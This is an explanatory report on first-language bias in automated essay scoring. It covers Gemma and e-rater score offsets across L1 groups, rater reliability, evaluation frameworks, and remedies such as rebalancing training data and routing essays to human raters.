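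If the models were only avoiding extreme scores, they would tend to lower the scores of a group with as many high-scoring essays as the German speakers, so this can't easily explain the result. Gayed takes the agreement between the two models as a sign that features of the writing, rather than a peculiarity of either model, cause the shift. But both tests used essays from the same corpus with the same human bands, so any problem with those bands would affect both. Liu, Qi and Lu also didn't separate their group comparisons by proficiency level, and they noted that the low agreement for Chinese speakers could come from a larger share of low-level essays.

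### The effect of a small training set

A small training set might also cause differences between groups. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested this on short answers to 21 questions from a California school science test. For each question, they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, separately on four training sets of the same size: answers by English learners only, by other students only, by both in their natural proportions, and by both in equal numbers.

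They then compared the average score gap between English learners and other students in the human and machine scores. With about 30,000 or 1,000 answers by English learners, none of the machine gaps differed significantly from the human gap. With about 200, two did:

| Training data, with about 200 answers by English learners | Median score gap | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores, for comparison | 0.49 | |
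| Natural proportions | 0.47 | 76.1% |
| Other students only | 0.43 | 74.3% |
| Equal numbers | 0.37 | 76.4% |
| English learners only | 0.14 | 53.9% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that bias is a concern only when the training set is small. But only five questions had about 1,000 answers by English learners. With so few questions, their statistical test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if the machine changes the gap in the same direction on every question, so the result for this set couldn't have been significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence for the largest training sets is better, because the median machine gaps were between 0.52 and 0.55, close to the human gap of 0.54.

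The two significant changes both made the gap smaller than in the human scores. For the model trained only on English learners, this may be because it scored essays inaccurately and gave many students similar scores. That explanation doesn't apply to the model trained on equal numbers, which was about as accurate as the one trained on natural proportions.

The study is only indirect evidence about offsets between L1 groups, because it doesn't compare students with the same human score and because science answers test English much less than essays do. Gemma's training set was also small, at 480 essays, but Liu, Qi and Lu trained on more than five times as many and still found the greatest leniency towards German speakers, so more data alone may not remove the effect.

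### Earlier differences in e-rater

Researchers at ETS have compared human and machine scores by language group since the 1990s. In 1999, Burstein and Chodorow, in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, tested e-rater on two prompts from the Test of Written English, with a separate model for each prompt. The average scores on a six-point scale were:

| First language | Prompt 1: human | Prompt 1: e-rater | Prompt 2: human | Prompt 2: e-rater |
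|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.83 | 3.67 | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Chinese | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.92 | 4.04 |
| Spanish | 3.96 | 3.70 | 4.07 | 3.69 |

The pattern of differences across language groups was statistically significant, but the share of essays on which e-rater and human raters agreed within a point didn't differ significantly between groups. That agreement averaged about 92%, but giving every essay a 4 would have reached about 84%, so the measure was too lenient to show much about group differences.

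Compared with human raters, e-rater scored Spanish speakers lower and Chinese speakers slightly higher. Gemma's offset was positive for Spanish speakers and negative for Chinese speakers. The tests and prompts were different, and Burstein and Chodorow didn't match writers on their human scores. Still, the reversal suggests that an offset's direction depends on the scorer as well as on the writing.

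A later version of e-rater, e-rater01, seems to have come closer to human scoring. *Beyond Essay Length*, a 2004 study of TOEFL essays, reports that human readers and e-rater01 showed the same pattern of score differences among Spanish, Arabic and Japanese speakers, even after controlling for length.

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) found that average human and e-rater scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, were almost identical for most groups. Essays from mainland China were an exception, with much higher scores from e-rater than from human raters. Essays from Taiwan did not show this gap, although the two places share a language. First language alone therefore can't explain the difference, and grouping all Chinese speakers together would have hidden it. Schooling or test preparation might matter more.

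In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) looked for the causes of such differences on the GRE. Human raters appeared to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater added up weighted features. For example, a rater might give no more than a 3 to any essay without a developed argument, however good its grammar, while a weighted sum would let good grammar make up for the missing argument. If one group more often writes fluent essays with undeveloped arguments, e-rater will score that group higher than raters do, even though it doesn't detect anyone's first language.

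ETS limited the effect on GRE candidates by using e-rater only to check the human score, with set limits on how far the two could differ. Differences between groups persist with newer models. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) found that both a traditional scorer and language models differed from human raters on essays by English learners, with larger overall gaps for the traditional scorer.

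### Finding the features behind an offset

An offset shows how much the scores differ, but not which features of the text cause the difference. With a feature-based scorer, differential feature functioning applies the same comparison to each feature, testing whether its values differ between L1 groups among writers with the same human score.

Loukina and colleagues removed every feature from their speech scorer for which first language accounted for more than 3% of the variation, leaving 34 of the 77 features. After retraining, the conditional score difference fell from 6.2% to 3.0%, but the overall difference rose from 1.7% to 4.5%, and the correlation with human scores fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

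This filter ignores how much weight the scorer gives each feature. For a scorer that adds up weighted features, the gap between groups A and B at a given human score is exactly

$$\bar S_A - \bar S_B = \sum_j b_j\,(\bar x_{jA} - \bar x_{jB})$$

where $b_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $\bar x_{jA}$ is its average in group A at that human score. Suppose that group A's essays are 0.3 standard deviations longer and use connectives a full standard deviation more often. If the weights are 0.60 for length and 0.05 for connectives, length adds 0.18 points to the gap and connectives add 0.05. But with two groups of equal size, L1 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in length and 20% in connectives. The 3% filter would remove connectives and keep length, the main source of the gap.

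Even this calculation can't show whether the differences in length reflect proficiency. It also doesn't work for a fine-tuned language model such as Gemma, which has no list of features with fixed weights. Gayed suggests rhetorical organisation, sentence structure and error patterns as possible causes but didn't test them. Controlled rewriting could test them. For example, researchers could add the commas that German speakers tend to leave out after opening phrases and measure how much Gemma's score changes.

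## Deciding whether a remaining difference is bias or real proficiency

When human raters put essays by German and Korean speakers in the same band, Gemma tends to give the German speakers higher scores. It may be using a shortcut, rewarding features of writing that go with first languages (L1s) whose speakers usually do well. The raters who scored its training essays may have favoured some groups, and Gemma may have learned the same bias. Or the German speakers in a band may write better English than the Korean speakers. More than one of these can be true. The distinction matters to a test provider because removing a real difference in proficiency would make the scores less accurate.

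### Why writers in the same band can differ

TOEFL11's medium band combines scores of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Suppose group A has 100 medium essays, with 30 at 2.5, 30 at 3 and 40 at 3.5. Group B is weaker overall, and its 100 medium essays have 40 at 2.5, 30 at 3 and 30 at 3.5. The averages are 3.05 and 2.95, so a perfect scorer would put group A 0.10 points ahead within the band.

Error in the human scores adds to this gap. A writer from a strong group who gets a 3 is more likely to have had an unlucky rating than a writer from a weak group who gets a 3. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the human scores, the share of their variance within a group that reflects the quality of the writing and not rater error. An essay from group $g$ with human score $H$ then has an expected quality of

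$$E[T \mid H, g] = \mu_g + \rho\,(H - \mu_g)$$

where $\mu_g$ is the group's average. With a reliability of 0.8 and group averages of 3.5 and 3.1, essays with a human score of 3 have expected qualities of 3.10 and 3.02. Finer score levels don't remove this gap. It is always $(1-\rho)$ times the difference between the group averages, and the conditional score difference would count it against a perfect scorer.

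### What Gemma's offsets fit

If real differences in proficiency cause the offsets, groups with a larger share of strong writers should have higher offsets, and they do. The offsets that Gayed reports for each language have a rank correlation of 0.96 with that group's share of high-band essays (a new calculation, like the others in this part). This pattern also accounts for Hindi and Italian, which don't fit well into a split between European and East Asian languages. Raters placed 58% of Hindi speakers' essays in the high band, but only 28% of Italian speakers' essays.

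The groups' average bands account for about two-thirds of the regional gap in offsets. If we fit a straight line to the eleven groups' average bands and offsets, the European groups are still 0.09 above the line on average and the East Asian groups 0.10 below it. With so few languages, the remaining gap could be chance.

We can also estimate how large the real differences within bands should be. The calculation here gives each L1 group a bell-shaped distribution of scores that matches its shares of low and high essays. It then finds how far European speakers should be ahead of East Asian speakers in each band:

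| Human band | Gap in Gemma's scores | Expected with error-free ratings | Expected with reliability 0.8 | Expected with reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

A reliability of about 0.8 is plausible for the average of two ratings, since it follows from a correlation of 0.66 between single ratings, as in the speech test that Loukina and colleagues analysed. At that level, real differences in proficiency would account for roughly 40% of Gemma's gap in the low band, half in the medium band and three-quarters in the high band. They would explain the whole medium-band gap only if reliability were close to 0.3, which seems too low for trained raters. These estimates depend on the assumed shape of the distributions, but they suggest that real differences in proficiency explain a large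 part of the gap and probably not all of it.

Another check compares the groups' overall averages, because random rater errors mostly cancel out over 1,100 essays. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the raters' scores put German speakers 0.64 ahead of Japanese speakers, and Gemma's scores put them between 0.71 and 0.73 ahead. If Gemma had scored like the raters but added a flat bonus for German speakers large enough to produce the offsets, its gap would have been about 0.3 wider than the raters'. It was less than 0.1 wider, so a flat bonus can't be the main explanation.

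A model that had learned the average score for each L1 would also pass this check. It would reproduce the overall gap and give the stronger groups higher scores within each band. An accurate scorer would produce the same pattern, because among essays with the same human score, those from stronger groups are better on average. Gayed leaves both explanations open, and ranking the groups by their share of high-scoring essays can't distinguish between them.

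### The French certification essays

Better human scores would help, and the French study by Wilkens and colleagues provides an example. Its essays come from the *Test de connaissance du français* (TCF), a certification test used for purposes such as immigration to Canada and French citizenship. The researchers selected the main corpus of 27,683 essays on 852 prompts from about 450,000 essays, balancing it across the six CEFR levels and the candidates' languages of use. A person's language of use is the one they use most in daily life, which may differ from their first language.

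A separate set of 961 essays reflects the test's actual mix of candidates. Between 9 and 55 raters scored each essay, with more raters where they disagreed. The study found only small language biases, all in the main corpus, among the 791 essays on which two raters differed by two levels.

Even those small biases may be partly due to chance. Wilkens and colleagues trained ten versions of each model and tested each on a different tenth of the corpus. If they calculated the measures separately for each version, each calculation typically used about 79 of these essays. With eight language categories, chance alone would then account for about 9% of the variation, compared with 11% for the largest conditional difference.

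The contrast with TOEFL11 could come from the sampling. If each language group has a similar spread of levels, a model has no differences in group averages to learn, and there is little reason to expect writers at the same level to differ by group. Balancing levels and languages separately wouldn't guarantee similar spreads, and the study doesn't publish the distribution of levels within each language.

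The labels are also better than TOEFL11's three bands because they have six levels. In the main corpus, an essay's label is usually the candidate's level across three writing tasks, provided that at least one rater gave the essay that level. The corpus also includes essays on which both raters agreed, and leaves out the rest. This reduces rater error but removes some of the essays where bias would be most likely to appear.

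The 961 essays are stronger evidence, because the researchers didn't balance them and many raters scored each one. With eight language categories, a sample of that size should usually be large enough to detect a difference that accounts for as little as 1.5% of the variation. But the French models output whole levels, so a slight bias toward one group within a level could go undetected by any measure. Having many raters rescore TOEFL11 essays would show more directly how much of Gemma's offset is real.

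The best model also compared better with human raters when the essays were carefully labeled. On the main corpus, individual raters had a higher QWK than the best model (0.91 against 0.89), but their own ratings had helped determine the labels. On the 961 carefully labeled essays, two randomly chosen raters reached 0.88 and 0.89, while the best model reached 0.92. Some of the apparent model error on an ordinary corpus is therefore error in the labels.

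### When all the raters share a bias

Several ratings per essay make it possible to separate random rater error from machine error. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for an open-source toolkit that evaluates scoring systems, estimates the variance of rater error from $N$ essays with two ratings each:

$$\sigma_e^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(H_{i1}-H_{i2})^2$$

The toolkit subtracts the error variance to estimate how well the machine predicts the true score, the average that a response would get from a very large number of raters. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give a related correction for a correlation:

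$$r(M, T) = \frac{r(M, H)}{\sqrt{r(H_1, H_2)}}$$

For the speech scorer that Loukina and colleagues tested, the correction raises the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.87.

But a true score in this sense is only the average score raters would give. If they all take half a point off essays with Korean-influenced phrasing, the true score for those essays is half a point too low, and adding more raters won't reveal the error.

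Comparing machine scores for essays with the same human score won't reveal whether raters mark Korean speakers down either. If the machine copies the deduction exactly, human and machine scores still match for every group. If it scores accurately instead, it will give Korean speakers with a human score of 3 higher scores than other people with a 3, because they are better writers than their human scores suggest. Gemma scored Korean speakers lower, so harsh rating alone can't explain its negative offset for them, though lenient rating could.

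Some biases do differ between raters. Eskin analysed an English writing placement test with many-facet Rasch measurement, partly to look for bias between Spanish and Japanese speakers. This statistical model estimates each rater's severity separately from the writers' ability and the difficulty of the tasks. It can show that one rater is harsher than colleagues on Japanese speakers, but if every rater is equally harsh on them, it will estimate that Japanese speakers have lower ability.

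### Comparing with the rest of the test

A measure that doesn't come from the essay's raters can help with both problems. Suppose that $R$ is a writer's combined score for reading and listening. An analyst can fit the same regression to the human scores and the machine scores:

$$H = a + bR + \gamma_g + \text{error}, \qquad M = a' + b'R + \delta_g + \text{error}$$

Here $\gamma_g$ is the difference in average human score between L1 group $g$ and a reference group at the same level of reading and listening, and $\delta_g$ is the same difference in machine scores. If $\gamma_g$ is −0.3 and $\delta_g$ is −0.4, the machine adds 0.1 points to a gap that already exists in the human scores. Matching on $R$ avoids the main problem with matching on the human score, which selects writers partly by their luck with the essay raters. TOEFL11 doesn't include scores for other sections, so only the test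 provider could do this for Gemma's essays.

The remaining difference of 0.3 could be rater bias, or it could be a real difference in writing proficiency. People can read a language much better than they write it, and the size of that gap may differ between groups because of how their schools teach English.

Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, made this kind of comparison for 15,000 students in American schools. They sorted the students into ten levels by their listening, reading and writing results, then compared the speaking scores of Spanish speakers with those of nine other L1 groups. In grades 9 to 12, the average gap in human scores between students at the same level was 0.20 standard deviations, which is moderate on a scale ETS uses. The gap was 0.025 standard deviations wider in the scores from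 BERT, which was trained on the human scores. Gaps in grades 2 and 3 were small.

Nearly all of the L1 gap in BERT's scores was already in the human scores. BERT scored automatic transcripts and had no access to accents, so either the gap reflected the students' words, or BERT inferred something about L1 from the transcripts and copied the raters' scoring. Kwako and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters are more lenient towards speakers who share their L1 background. They also suggest that rater bias may be smaller in writing than in speaking, because essay raters don't hear an accent.

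None of these comparisons measures real proficiency directly. Yaneva and von Davier point out in *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023) that nobody can observe the true differences between groups, whether people or machines do the scoring. Researchers can only check whether several imperfect measures agree.

### The Williamson framework

A widely used framework for automated scoring asks for several kinds of evidence. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), list five:

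| Evidence | What the provider should check | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the construct | Whether the scorer measures what the task and rubric are meant to measure | None |
| Agreement with human scores | Whether machine and human scores match | QWK of at least 0.70, no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans; average scores within 0.15 standard deviations |
| Independent measures | Whether machine scores relate to other test sections and outside measures as human scores do | None |
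| Generalisation | Whether the results hold for other tasks and test forms | None |
| Consequences | How machine scoring affects decisions, overall and for subgroups | Average scores within 0.10 standard deviations for each subgroup |

The numerical limits all concern how closely the machine's scores match human raters' scores, so a scorer that copies rater bias can pass all of them. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) likewise distinguishes consistency with human scores across groups from a fair test, in which scores mean the same thing for everyone.

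Providers often report even less than the framework asks for. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), the standardised mean difference is typically the only subgroup analysis they carry out or report. RSMTool no longer uses the framework's original formula for subgroup differences because the results depended too much on how scores were distributed.

Gemma's results show how hard the limits are to interpret. Its overall QWK of 0.702 just passes the 0.70 limit, but only Turkish and Korean speakers reach 0.70 as separate groups, even though Korean speakers share the lowest offset. The QWK limit would therefore identify the wrong groups. The limits can also conflict with other measures. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item that had a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in average scores, but its machine scores removed only 25% of the error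 in predicting the true score.

Independent measures provide the most useful evidence for deciding whether an L1 difference is real, but there is no numerical limit for this evidence. A provider could reasonably set a limit in advance for $\delta_g - \gamma_g$, the part of the gap that the machine adds.

### Choosing a remedy

The simplest precaution is to keep L1 out of the scorer's inputs. Two people who submit the same text then get the same score, which is easy to explain to candidates and hard to argue against. But a large language model can infer L1 from the text, so it could still use L1 as a shortcut. Leaving L1 out can also make group averages less accurate if the text features are weak. The provider should still collect L1 for audits, because nobody could calculate an offset without it.

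Rebalancing the training data addresses the shortcut more directly. If every L1 group has the same spread of scores, the model can't learn that one group usually does better. But it is hard to find enough essays. To give the three bands equal weight, each of the 15 low-band essays by German speakers in TOEFL11 would have to count about 24 times. The German essays would then be only about as informative as 128 equally weighted ones, and the model might learn the quirks of a few writers. Cutting every group to 15 low-band essays would be worse. A provider with as many essays as the TCF can balance its data much more easily, but balancing doesn't correct biased ratings.

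A more elaborate option is to train the model to represent essays of similar quality in similar ways, whoever wrote them. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) reports that this reduced a scoring bias against highly proficient second-language writers by 39.9% and improved overall accuracy. It also notes that adversarial training often reduces accuracy a lot. But the contrastive method needs a measure of quality, usually the human score. If writers with the same human score really differ in proficiency, training the model to represent their essays similarly removes some of that difference too. For Gemma in the medium band, the real difference might be about half of the gap.

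With a feature-based scorer, the developer can drop or redefine the features that cause an offset. Dropping them is quick but can remove evidence of proficiency. In the speech scorer that Loukina and colleagues tested, dropping features reduced one measure of unfairness but increased another.

Redefining a feature is often better than removing it. Wilkens and colleagues found that their French models relied heavily on spelling errors. One writer had replaced "e" with "è" throughout an essay, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A native speaker could easily understand the text, but the scorer handled it poorly. Counting a repeated error only once would reduce the penalty while keeping spelling in the score. It could also help writers whose first language leads them to repeat a particular mistake. With a fine-tuned language model, the developer would have to change the training data or the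 essays' text instead.

Human raters can catch problems of this kind and off-topic answers. France Éducation International, which runs the TCF, now uses an automated scorer alongside human raters. Enright and Quinlan describe a similar design for one TOEFL writing task in *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners*, where a person and e-rater each rate the essay. Having a person read every essay is safest, but it loses much of the saving from automation, and the person may share the bias that the machine learned.

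A provider can save money by sending only doubtful cases to people. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) suggests sending answers with mid-range predicted scores, because that is where machines make most of their errors on short answers. This would work badly for Gemma, which placed 60% of the TOEFL11 essays in the medium band. Those essays contain 63% of its errors, so choosing essays at random would be almost as effective. Essays scored just above or below a boundary between bands are probably better candidates, since a small offset can change their band.

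Disagreement between models is another possible signal that an essay needs human review. In the French study, most of the essays that only some models got right had needed 55 raters, so the models tended to disagree where people did. But 94% of the essays that every model got wrong had needed only nine raters. If several models learn the same L1 shortcut, they will agree on the essays it affects, and those essays won't reach a human rater. The provider should therefore also send human raters a random sample from each L1 group, including essays on which the models agree, without showing them the machine scores.
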